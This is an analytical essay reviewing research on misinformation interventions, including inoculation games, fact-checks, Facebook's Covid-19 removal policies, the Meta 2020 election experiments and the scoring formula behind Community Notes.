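Discernment is the gap between how far people believe true claims and how far they believe false ones. Suppose training cuts belief in false claims from 40% to 30%, but also cuts belief in true claims from 70% to 60%. Discernment stays at 30 points, so people have become more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false. Measuring only belief in false claims would make this look like progress.

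A researcher who asks only about false headlines cannot see this. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) point out that Basol and colleagues also collected ratings of true headlines but left them out of their paper. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham obtained the data from five papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about Covid-19, and analysed the ratings of true and false headlines together.

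They did not just subtract one average from the other, because the gap can change even when judgement does not. Suppose each headline gives a reader some impression of truth, and the reader believes every headline above a certain threshold. True headlines score two standard deviations higher than false ones on average. If the threshold is at the average for false headlines, the reader believes 50% of the false headlines and 98% of the true ones, a gap of 48 points. If the reader becomes more suspicious and moves the threshold halfway towards the average for true headlines, the figures become 16% and 84%, a gap of 68 points. The gap has grown by 20 points, although the headlines give the same impressions as before.

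Modirrousta-Galian and Higham therefore used a measure that covers every possible threshold. As in the tests of deepfake detectors, it is effectively how often a person rates a true headline above a false one. Among Basol and colleagues' players, the score rose from 73% before the game to 75% after it, which could easily be due to chance. A separate index showed a clear rise in the players' general tendency to call headlines false.

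The pattern was similar in most of the other data. The largest study, with 13,564 players, did show an improvement, from 88% to 91%. But its false headlines were invented, while its true ones came from major news events many players would already have known about. People who played *Go Viral!* were no better at telling true from false immediately afterwards. They had improved a week later, but so had people who played Tetris.

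Four teams of psychology students reached much the same conclusion with new participants. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports that all four replicated Basol and colleagues' finding that the game lowered belief in false tweets. The teams also included more true tweets than the original study, and belief in those fell as much, or almost as much.

The developers' side, including van der Linden, replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It too separated judgement from suspicion, and found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious in general. Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*,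 calls this "a direct rebuttal" of the earlier reanalysis.

The dispute continued in *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025), which revisited an Indian study of 1,002 people. In that study, playing *Bad News* had improved judgement with an effect size of 0.45. But all the participants had rated one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so they may have improved only because the second set was easier. Seabrooke and colleagues recruited 150 Indians and swapped the sets for half of them. The score was 73% before the game and 72% after it. Their sample was too small to rule out a slight improvement, and each test contained only two true headlines.

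Simchon and colleagues' analysis deserves more weight when judging inoculation as a whole, because it covers far more people and includes videos. The case for *Bad News* itself is weaker. Of the 14 earlier experiments on the game that Seabrooke and colleagues list, only the Indian one shows a statistically significant improvement in judgement of 0.2 or more.

The game's developers have also tried to fix the weakness by adding exercises that give players feedback (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024, *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*). By Seabrooke and colleagues' figures, in one experiment the game with feedback improved judgement by only 0.06, but it raised suspicion about half as much as the game alone did.

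All these tests divide headlines into good and bad, so they provide little evidence about accurate but misleading stories, such as some widely read Facebook posts about vaccines.

### Scepticism towards true news

The same side effect appears with interventions other than inoculation. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. The 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw two Facebook-style posts, then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two invented ones on a four-point scale.

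In the United States, ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in false claims by 0.14 points and in true ones by 0.13. This is close to the imaginary training above, where suspicion rose and discernment did not change. A standard fact-check did better, lowering belief in false claims by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. Fact-checking was the only approach that improved discernment, and only in the United States. In Poland, ordinary coverage of misinformation made discernment worse, and in Hong Kong no treatment had a significant effect. The researchers had designed an alternative version of each treatment to avoid reducing belief in true claims, but these versions did no better.

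The American effects, good and bad, had disappeared a week later. So one fact-check is unlikely to leave anyone permanently distrustful, though people who constantly read about misinformation might be affected for longer. Meta partly funded the study, and Hoes and colleagues added this to their declaration of interests in a later correction.

A loss of belief in true news matters more when more of the news is true. Suppose 5 out of every 100 stories a person sees are false. If training lowers belief in everything by 10 percentage points, the person believes 0.5 fewer false stories and 9.5 fewer true ones, or 19 true stories rejected for every false one. An experiment with equal numbers of true and false headlines doesn't show this imbalance.

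### Fighting false news or promoting reliable news

In *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (2022), Acerbi, Altay and Mercier use this arithmetic to argue about priorities. They assume that 5% of the news people see is misinformation and that people believe 30% of it. They estimate from experiments that people accept only 60% of reliable news. They score the health of the information environment by subtracting the number of false stories people accept from the number of reliable stories they accept, per 100 stories seen.

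People therefore accept 57 of the 95 reliable stories and 1.5 of the 5 false ones, and subtracting the second number from the first gives a score of 55.5. Ending all belief in misinformation would raise the score to 57. Raising acceptance of reliable news from 60% to 61.6% would have the same effect, because 1.6% of 95 is about 1.5. In the paper's simulations, where belief varies from person to person, a rise of about one point was enough. Even if people believed 90% of misinformation, ending that belief would improve the score only as much as raising acceptance of reliable news by about four points.

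One objection is that some false stories do far more damage than others. Acerbi and colleagues reply that any falsehood could have a true counterpart, and that accepting the truth would then do as much good as believing the falsehood does harm. This reply seems weak, because someone who reads that pricking a finger treats a stroke may never come across the correction.

The score is also a poor target, because the best way to maximise it would be to encourage gullibility. A person who believed everything would score 90, far above the 55.5 of the more careful public in the model. Acerbi and colleagues call the score a "rough index", and it does show how little we can gain by fighting false news alone, but it fails as a proxy once people try to maximise it.

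It is also unclear how to raise trust in reliable news. Acerbi and colleagues cite experiments in which readers found a story more credible when a box explained who had reported it and how. But labels that rate the reliability of news sources have often had no effect. Acerbi and colleagues advise only on where to put additional effort, and their arithmetic on that point is persuasive. They don't recommend dismantling existing work against misinformation, since that work may be one reason misinformation is rare.

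### How long the effects last, and what people do

A treatment that fades within days would need constant repetition. The YouTube team asked its question a median of 18 hours after people watched the video. Later research found that the effect of the emotional language video fades within 48 hours. The effect of *Bad News* was negligible after nine weeks unless researchers kept testing the players, which may have reminded them of the lesson. Neuroscience News describes a University of Oxford study in which resistance lasted as long as people remembered their training, and reminders extended it. In Weinberg's terms, inoculation is more like the contraceptive pill than the IUD, because it keeps working only if people repeat it.

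Most studies still measure what people say they would do. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*, for example, Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) measured willingness to share. But two other teams published trials in 2025 that recorded what people did.

In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in which 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed. Partway down, some saw the emotional language video from the YouTube test and others saw an unrelated one. The researchers recorded how long each person looked at a post and whether they liked or shared it.

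The video reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts in only one experiment, with an effect of 0.16, and the feed in that experiment contained only invented posts written to test for emotional manipulation. The effect disappeared when the researchers added invented posts that used other techniques, and it did not appear with real tweets. People had apparently learned to recognise the technique when the feed resembled a test of it, but did not apply the lesson while browsing. The real tweets are a less conclusive test, though, because an emotional tweet is not necessarily manipulative and people may have no reason to stop sharing it. Pennycook, who helped to develop accuracy prompts, co-wrote the study, and Roozenbeek and van der Linden had tested his method in 2021, so each side has usefully criticised the other's work.

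In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (2025), Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues ran the same video as an advertisement on Twitter, now X. They drew up lists from 967,640 accounts and compared what the people assigned to each video later posted. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of the tweets with links in each group led to unreliable sites. In the second, they found no meaningful change in emotional language either.

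The video may still have worked. Because of Twitter's privacy rules, the advertisements reached only about 7.5% of the people on the lists, and the researchers could not tell which ones. If the video had cut a certain kind of post by 20% among those who saw it, the average for the whole group would have fallen by only 1.5%, which would be very hard to detect among millions of tweets.

The team also showed how easily someone could have reported a success. When they compared posts from before and after the campaign began, the results depended on whether they looked at one hour, six hours or a day, and some statistically significant effects pointed in opposite directions. One of their charts contained 576 comparisons, of which five or six would look significant by chance at the threshold they chose.

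## Pandemic and election claims, 2020 to today: what removing falsehoods missed

Prompts, games and labels all leave a false claim where people can still read it. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, platforms decided that some claims were too risky to leave up and began deleting them. Until then, Facebook had usually left false stories up but shown them to fewer people. Deletion made the company's definition of a falsehood matter much more, because users can't argue about a post that has been removed.

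### From labels to removal

Facebook also put warnings on about 40 million posts about Covid-19 in March 2020, according to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* by Rosen (2020), who was in charge of this work at the company. The warnings were based on around 4,000 articles by fact-checkers, and Facebook used matching software to apply each article to about 10,000 posts on average. Rosen reported that 95% of the time, people who saw a warning did not go on to view the post. He did not say how often people open similar posts that carry no warning, so the figure doesn't show how much the warnings achieved.

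At first Facebook removed only false claims that could lead to "imminent physical harm". Rosen's examples were the claims that drinking bleach cures the virus and that physical distancing does nothing to stop it spreading. By mid-April the company had deleted hundreds of thousands of such posts. It also began to notify people who had liked or commented on a deleted post, and later told them which post it was and why it was false.

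Facebook was slower to delete false claims about vaccines. It had reduced how many people saw them, and began removing them only in December 2020, according to Cheney (2021), in *Facebook ramps up fight against COVID-19 vaccine misinformation*. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and others, it published a longer list of banned claims. The list included claims that vaccines cause autism, that they don't prevent the diseases they are meant to, that catching a disease is safer than getting the vaccine, and that Covid-19 was "man-made or manufactured". Facebook might close any page, group or account that repeatedly shared them.

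### The origin of the virus

The claim that COVID-19 was man-made differed from the others because nobody had established where the virus came from, whereas researchers had studied vaccines and autism for many years. On 26 May 2021, three and a half months after banning the claim, Facebook allowed it again "in light of ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19". *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made* (Morris, 2021) reported that questions about the origin had become more pronounced in the previous week.

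Nobody has shown that the claim Facebook banned is true, though people sometimes tell the story as if it were. The New York University researchers wrote in Noema in 2025 that intelligence officials now consider a laboratory leak a credible theory, which is much weaker than saying that it happened. Facebook's mistake was to treat the question as settled in February 2021, when the evidence could not settle it. The ban would have been premature even if investigators had later proved that the virus came from an animal market.

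Facebook's wording also conflated the idea that scientists engineered the virus with the idea that they collected a natural virus that then escaped by accident. Only an engineered virus would be "man-made or manufactured". But a user who writes that the virus came from a laboratory could mean either, and a moderator with a few seconds to decide can't ask which. The Noema essay says platforms moderated the "lab leak theory" for months, without separating the two.

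In effect, Facebook used the agreement of health organisations as a proxy for truth. It is fairly reliable for questions scientists have studied for decades, but much less so for a recent event they are still investigating. The ban also went beyond the company's original reason for deleting posts. Someone who thinks the virus came from a laboratory may distrust scientists as a result, but the claim contains no dangerous advice.

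By July 2022 Meta's Oversight Board was considering whether the company should soften the rest of its Covid rules, according to Fortune (2022).

### Fewer posts, but no clear fall in engagement

Facebook had much better evidence against most of the other claims on its list, so whether deleting them worked is a separate question. The best study of this, *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023), followed 206 public pages and groups that opposed vaccines and 110 that supported them. Only administrators can post on a page, but any member can post in a group.

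The researchers measured weekly posts and engagement for the year up to 15 November 2020. Three days later, Facebook removed one of its largest anti-vaccine pages, and the wider bans soon followed. The researchers projected the earlier trends forward and compared them with actual posts and engagement up to February 2022. They used the pro-vaccine pages and groups as a check, since news about vaccines should affect interest on both sides.

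| | Posts, compared with trend | Engagement, compared with trend |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | 51% lower | no significant change |
| Anti-vaccine groups | 68% lower | 33% higher |
| Pro-vaccine pages | 28% lower | 22% lower |
| Pro-vaccine groups | no significant change | no significant change |

The number of posts was a misleading measure of the policy's success. By the end of the study, Facebook had removed 37 of the 114 anti-vaccine pages and 28 of the 92 anti-vaccine groups. Posts in the groups fell by two-thirds, but engagement rose, so each remaining post drew roughly four times as much engagement as the trends implied.

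These results don't prove that removal failed. For anti-vaccine pages, the estimate is so imprecise that engagement could have been anywhere from 72% below the trend to 90% above it, so the policy may have reduced it a good deal. Engagement in anti-vaccine groups rose, but the rise was not significantly larger than the change in pro-vaccine groups, of which there were only eight. The first Covid vaccines also arrived just as the bans began, so engagement might have risen much further without the bans. The study does show that a large fall in posts is poor evidence of a fall in engagement.

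Broniatowski and colleagues think that many users still wanted anti-vaccine material and found it elsewhere. Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, which moderated less, became about three times as common. A simulation also matched the data best when the researchers assumed that readers had moved to the remaining pages and groups. Spam filters work with users' wishes because few people look for spam, but Facebook was trying to keep people from material they had chosen to follow.

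Facebook's design helped anti-vaccine pages and groups. The pages linked to one another, so a reader who lost one could find another. Some pages and groups posted the same link within 33 seconds of each other, so copies remained if Facebook deleted one. Such coordinated posting fell by more than half after the bans, but new groups formed and reconnected some of the old ones. News Feed also kept promoting posts that drew strong reactions.

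A larger share of posts on the anti-vaccine pages also began to allege severe side effects, hospitalisation or death. The researchers suggest that page administrators concentrated on claims that Facebook's rules did not yet cover. People may also have talked more about side effects once they could get the vaccine.

The study covers only public pages and groups, and engagement, like sharing, is only a proxy for what people believe or do.

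### Accurate stories that put people off vaccines

Many alarming stories about vaccines were true, so a ban on falsehoods did not cover them. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the effect of such stories in a May 2024 paper in Science. They reasoned that a headline changes behaviour on a large scale only if it is persuasive and many people see it, so they measured persuasion and exposure separately and then combined them, as MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains.

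To measure persuasion, the researchers ran two survey experiments, which the vaccine news site VaccineNation describes. In the first, 8,603 Americans said how willing they were to take a Covid vaccine before and after seeing either a neutral post or one of 40 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing one false claim lowered willingness by 1.5 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely, and some false claims had no such effect.

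The second experiment tested 90 widely shared articles about vaccines on another 10,122 people. Other participants rated whether each headline was surprising, plausible, familiar or favourable to one party, and whether it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. Only the harm rating consistently predicted how far a headline lowered willingness to be vaccinated. Once the researchers accounted for that rating, it made no significant difference whether the headline was false or whether the article came from a mainstream outlet or a low-quality website.

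The team then searched Facebook's records for the first three months of 2021 and found 13,206 links about Covid vaccines that users had publicly shared more than 100 times. They used language software and ratings from ordinary people to predict how persuasive each headline was, then multiplied that prediction by the number of views.

People viewed these links 2.7 billion times, but links that fact-checkers had flagged received only 8.7 million of those views, or 0.3%. Spread across Facebook's 233 million American users, that is roughly 0.037 views each. If one view lowers willingness to get vaccinated by 1.5 points, the average user's willingness falls by about 0.056 points, close to the paper's own estimate of 0.05. The estimated drop from unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine was 2.28 points, about 46 times as much, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts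 drove COVID vaccine reluctance*.

So the flagged posts did more harm per view, but relatively few people saw them. The most viewed link was a Chicago Tribune article whose headline said that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a Covid vaccine and that officials were investigating why. It received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The article said the cause of death was still unknown, but most people on social media probably read only the headline.

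A headline like this can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose one healthy adult in a thousand dies each year. In a group of a million, about 38 will die in any fortnight, whether or not they have been vaccinated. Once millions of people have been vaccinated, reporters can almost always find a recent vaccine recipient who has died. A reader who learns of one death can't tell whether more people are dying than usual.

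The figure of 46 should be interpreted with care. Flagged links may have had so few views partly because Facebook was demoting them and, from December 2020, also deleting false vaccine claims, so the low number could mean that moderation worked. The data also covered only links, not photographs, videos or plain text, where false claims may be more common. Including those formats would increase the estimated total harm but might reduce the ratio.

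The experiments also measured intentions just after people had seen a headline. *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets* (2024) points out that the team extrapolated from a set of headlines to the views on Facebook, and instead combines the locations of anti-vaccine tweets with vaccination records for each American county in a model of the epidemic. Allen estimated that about 3 million more Americans might have had the vaccine if they had not seen the sceptical stories, but in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) she called this a "back-of-the-envelope" figure. A fall of 2.3 percentage points among 233 million people would be about 5.4 million, so her lower figure presumably allows for people who don't act on their intentions. Someone who saw ten alarming headlines may also have reacted less to the tenth than to the first.

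Even if the true ratio were 10 rather than 46, it would matter a great deal for a policy that deals only with falsehoods. But Allen and colleagues counted a story as harmful if it made people less willing to be vaccinated, whether or not it gave them a false belief. A careful report of a genuine side effect would also make people less willing, and some of them would have good reason. A platform that deleted stories for being harmful in this sense would be promoting vaccination rather than preventing deception. The ratio therefore doesn't show that Facebook should have deleted the doctor's story.

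The researchers called the conflict with free expression "an extremely challenging normative question". Rand advised journalists to ask whether a headline is true and also whether it is likely to leave people with a false impression. Allen wanted platforms to prioritise reviewing posts from the people and organisations with the most followers. Both suggestions seem sensible, although an editor who needs clicks has a reason to ignore Rand's.

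### Experiments during the 2020 election

Allen gives a similar example from politics. The most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 presidential election was about military ballots, mostly for Donald Trump, found in the rubbish. The story was true, but the headline left out that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

During that election, Meta worked with outside academics on unusually large experiments. Users who agreed to take part were randomly assigned different versions of their feeds for about three months and answered surveys about politics. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced some users' algorithmically ranked Facebook feeds with ones that showed the newest posts first. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied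 23,377 users and showed some of them less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. A third experiment hid all reshared posts.

All three changes affected what people saw. Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded sources' share of content from 53.7% to 36.2%. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that hiding reshared posts reduced the share of untrustworthy news from 6.2% to 2.5%. But showing the newest posts first raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds.

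But none of the changes had a measurable effect on political polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues also measured belief in false claims, one of eight attitudes they had chosen in advance, and could rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight.

Another experiment paid people $150 to stay off Facebook for the six weeks before the election. They became slightly better at telling true claims from false ones (0.042 standard deviations), though this was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. They also became worse at recognising recent news (0.098 standard deviations). Staying off Facebook had no detectable effect on whether they thought the election was legitimate.

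These results are strong evidence about the effect of changing one person's feed for a few weeks during a heated campaign, but much weaker evidence about the effect of social media on a whole country over ten years. Changing a participant's feed did not change their friends' feeds, what politicians said or what television covered. If Facebook has changed politics mainly by changing how politicians and journalists behave, both groups in an experiment will have felt the effect equally, and comparing them will not reveal it.

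The comparison in the feed experiment is also disputed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Facebook made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election, some of which were meant to show people less from untrustworthy sources. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so the ranked feed used for comparison was not Facebook's usual one. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from election day until early March.

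This could account for a large part of the reported difference. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the newest-first feed. If the newest-first feed contained 10 untrustworthy items in every 100, the ranked feed contained 5.9. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's figure by 24%, it would have been 7.8 without them, which is only 22% lower than 10. This is only a rough guide, because the changes covered just part of the experiment and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. A surge in false claims about the election may also have hidden part of the changes' effect.

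Courthouse News reports that the editor of Science asked Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, about the changes. Wagner said Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Wagner had earlier called the studies rigorous but complained that Meta's influence over the agenda made the researchers less independent.

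The objection weakens the finding about exposure more than the finding about attitudes. If the emergency changes left unusually little untrustworthy content in the ranked feed, the two groups' exposure to it differed more than it normally would, and their attitudes still did not measurably diverge. But Bagchi and colleagues warn that some of the other results might not hold at another time.

Their analysis also suggests that Facebook could reduce exposure to bad sources when it wanted to, by changing the ranking instead of judging each claim. A later study in the Meta project found that views of widely shared misinformation fell to almost zero in the two weeks before the election. Facebook later withdrew the emergency measures, and some employees have said it did so for the sake of growth.

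Yet on 6 January 2021 a mob stormed the Capitol, claiming that Trump had won. In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’*, Allen and Rand point out that Trump's claims about the election had reached large audiences on television as well as online, and that platforms often exempted politicians from fact-checking. A platform could remove nearly all the posts that fact-checkers had rated false and still not act against the most influential source of the belief that Trump had won.

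### How large is the harm?

By 2024 researchers were arguing openly about whether online misinformation was a major problem. The New York University researchers had spent years measuring how well corrections work. In their Noema essay, they sort the criticisms of the field into three groups.

The definitional critique is that researchers and platforms can't always sort information into true and false, especially in a crisis, when people are still discovering the facts. The main example is the origin of Covid-19. The prevalence critique is that false news makes up too little of what most people see (0.15% by one estimate) to explain much. The causal critique is that people who see a lot of false news mostly agreed with it beforehand, so their beliefs explain their reading better than the reverse.

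*The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence for the causal critique. The researchers surveyed Americans repeatedly during the 2020 campaign and the pandemic, and tracked the devices of more than 1,600 of them. Before each survey, they picked true and false stories that were then popular on social media. People who spent more time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram were no worse at telling the true stories from the false ones. The researchers measured time on each platform but did not measure what people saw there, and they accept that the result could be different for the few who see most of the false news.

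In one of two opposing papers in the same issue of Nature in June 2024, Ceren Budak and colleagues argued that exposure to false and inflammatory content is "low" and "concentrated among a narrow fringe", and that public debate overstates its effects. Bagchi and colleagues think Budak's team relied partly on the disputed feed experiment for its claim that algorithms have little effect on exposure. If so, that claim is weaker than it looked, but the evidence that exposure is concentrated comes from many other studies.

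Ullrich Ecker and colleagues argued that misinformation is a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. Ecker has also argued that misinformation can be both a symptom of deeper problems, such as distrust or polarisation, and a cause. For example, a woman who already distrusts her doctor may look for reasons to refuse a vaccine. If she finds a false claim that convinces her, her distrust explains why she was looking, but the claim still affected what she did.

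Much of the disagreement is about what counts as misinformation. Allen and Rand note that people who call it rare usually mean invented stories from disreputable websites, such as the one about the Pope endorsing Trump. If the word covers anything that leaves people misinformed, including misleading headlines in respectable newspapers and false statements by presidents, then misinformation is common and influential. Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024), in *Misinformed about misinformation*, make the same criticism of Budak and colleagues' definition. They would rather ask when and how misinformation affects particular communities than whether it affects society in general. According to the Pulitzer Center, a 2023 survey of 150 experts found that they, too, often disagreed about which kinds of content count.

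A wider definition can cover too much. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets and few restrictions on speech, argues that a rule against misleading content would let moderators act against nearly anything, because almost every opinion article leaves out some context. It also lists statements about Covid-19 that people have called misinformation, or could, although they are not plainly false. These include the claim that the virus started in a laboratory in Wuhan and a person's warning about their own bad reaction to the vaccine.

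That goes too far, since some omissions are much worse than others, and the nine ballots are a good example. But Cato is right that the choice has a drawback. Facebook could enforce a narrow rule fairly consistently, but the rule would miss most of the stories that put people off vaccines. A wide rule would cover those stories, but moderators would have to decide which true facts readers should have seen together. Allen and Rand suggest using experiments to find out which content gives people false beliefs. This would be better than relying on a moderator's instinct, though somebody would still have to choose which beliefs to test.

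Researchers can therefore accept most of the prevalence critique and still think that people are badly misinformed. The causal critique also looks weaker outside the study of false news. In experiments, Allen found that a single headline could change what people intended to do, at least briefly, and the headlines with the largest total effect were mostly not false.

The New York University researchers concede that nobody can know how much worse things would have been if platforms had done nothing. But they think the field treated a problem of trust and identity as a mechanical one "with mechanical solutions". They prefer projects that answer people's questions before they hear a rumour. In 2023, for example, Brown University's Information Futures Lab helped set up a bilingual WhatsApp group for Hispanic communities in South Florida. People asked how to get a mammogram without enough insurance,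 or how others were coping with side effects from a fourth Covid shot. The essay gives no measurements of what the group achieved, and answering questions one at a time is slow. But this approach does address the demand for information that, in Broniatowski and colleagues' account, deletion left in place.

### Claims that can hurt someone today

The case for removal is much stronger for a post that tells people to drink bleach. Nobody needs an investigation to know the advice is dangerous, and readers lose nothing useful if it is deleted. A label is a poor substitute because a frightened person may act before reading it, and fact-checkers can take days.

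Low prevalence is also less reassuring here. If 200,000 people see the post and one in 20,000 follows the advice, ten people poison themselves. The average belief of the 200,000 would hardly move, so an experiment like those run during the election would show no effect. Cato may be right to doubt that misinformation led large numbers of people to do things like drinking bleach, but harm to ten people would be enough to justify deleting a post that has no value to anyone else.

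Deleting the advice can protect many of the people at risk, who would only have come across it by chance, though it will not stop someone determined to find it. Broniatowski and colleagues studied pages and groups whose followers had sought them out, so we can learn little from their results about people who find such advice by chance.

Facebook's first rule, against false claims that could cause imminent physical harm, was aimed at such posts, but it was sometimes hard to apply. Facebook used it against the claim that physical distancing is ineffective, although the benefit of distancing depends on the setting, as Sarewitz said of masks. The later list dropped the requirement of imminent harm and relied on health organisations to say which claims had been debunked. As a result, it included both a question about the origin of a virus and a claim about autism.

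## Community Notes, 2021 to today: replacing official verdicts with agreement between opponents

Facebook's bans depended on health organisations and fact-checkers to say what was false, and many people did not trust them. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a paper by a team at Twitter (now X), cites a 2019 survey in which about 70% of American Republicans said that fact-checkers tended to favour one side. In January 2021, Twitter began testing Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes, a system that needs no official verdict. Users write short notes on posts they think misleading, usually with a link to a source, and other users rate the notes. Everyone else sees a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

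### The scoring formula

Twitter's early rule was to show a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". But contributors tend to approve of notes from their own side and reject notes from the other, so a large enough group could get its own notes through. Wojcik and colleagues replaced the count with a formula that separates a note's general appeal from its appeal to one side:

*predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

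A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and an "unhelpful" one as 0. The software is given only these ratings, not anyone's politics, and searches for the numbers that best reproduce them. A rater's viewpoint is their position on whatever line best separates people who disagree. On X, that line closely matches political ideology, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026).

Suppose that the mean and everyone's leniency are zero, and that raters stand at either +1 or −1.

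| | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | Prediction for a rater at +1 | Prediction for a rater at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| Note B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

For note A, the predictions are 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70 and 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50. (The formula can give values below 0 or above 1.) One side strongly likes note A and the other rejects it, while both sides moderately like note B. In 2022 a note needed a helpfulness score of at least 0.40, so Twitter would have shown only note B.

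The formula matters most when one side outnumbers the other. If 90 raters are at +1 and 10 are at −1, the average prediction is 0.58 for note A and 0.49 for note B, so a plain average would favour note A, the partisan one, although its helpfulness score would still be 0.10.

The software penalises large values when fitting these numbers, and in 2022 the penalty was five times as heavy for helpfulness as for viewpoint. It therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, and a note earns a high helpfulness score only if people at both ends of the line liked it. Twitter also ignored raters whose early ratings differed too often from notes' provisional results. This check and a similar one on note writers removed about half of all raters.

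X still uses this kind of model, but the 0.40 threshold is best treated as the 2022 figure, because the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) describes the threshold in X's public code as variable. The minimum number of ratings was five in 2022, and X's staff now put the effective minimum at ten in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Notes with few ratings also get lower scores, because there is less evidence to outweigh the penalty.

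### What a note does to a post

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in a survey of Twitter users in April 2022. People who saw a misleading tweet with a note were about 26% less likely to agree with its claim than people who saw the tweet alone. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, although nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans called the notes helpful.

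The survey also asked whether the tweet was accurate, and the notes had no significant effect on the answers. The researchers suspect that some people accept that a claim is wrong but still call the tweet accurate because they think it expresses a larger truth. If the researchers had asked only about accuracy, as many studies do, they would have concluded that the notes failed.

In a separate experiment on Twitter itself, users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. Outside researchers have since found larger effects on posts as a whole. Miller and colleagues cite Slaughter and colleagues, who found that reposts fell 46% after a note appeared, and Chuai and colleagues, who found that spread fell 62% and authors' odds of deleting the post doubled. Notes can also provoke people. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues,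 2026) reviews research in which replies became 13% angrier after a note appeared.

The notes themselves seem reliable. When Matthew Allen and colleagues checked notes about Covid-19 and vaccines, they judged 97% of them entirely accurate.

### Late notes and missing notes

A note can have these effects only once it appears, and most notes never do. Mohammadi and colleagues analysed the 1.6 million notes that contributors wrote in the system's first four years. Only 8.3% reached "Helpful" status, and 87.7% were still waiting for more ratings. Among posts with a proposed note, 13.55% displayed one at some point.

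The notes that appeared took 26 hours on average. Other estimates range from 15 hours to almost 66, depending on the period and the notes included. For misleading health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 before raters reached a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026) finds that 10.1% of health notes became Helpful. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) finds that notes started late are less likely to succeed.

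Renault and colleagues estimated that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience by the time its note appears. If the note then cuts the remaining spread by 46%, it prevents about 9% of the post's total spread. If only 13.55% of the posts that somebody tried to correct get a note, and all those posts have equal audiences, the system prevents a little over 1% of their total spread. This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different studies and popular posts attract more notes, but it explains how the system can achieve little even when individual notes work well.

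In 2024, Chuai and colleagues found much the same for the system as a whole. Engagement with misleading posts did not fall significantly after Twitter introduced the notes. They thought the notes "might be too slow" for the early stage when posts spread fastest.

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) tested a possible long-term benefit of notes, that they make people more careful about what they post, and found no detectable effect. Other users reposted the corrected accounts' new posts less in the first week after a correction, but not in the three weeks after that.

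### When opponents do not agree

Note A in the example could be a petty partisan remark or an accurate correction that one side refuses to accept. The formula gives it 0.10 either way, because the only evidence it uses is who liked the note.

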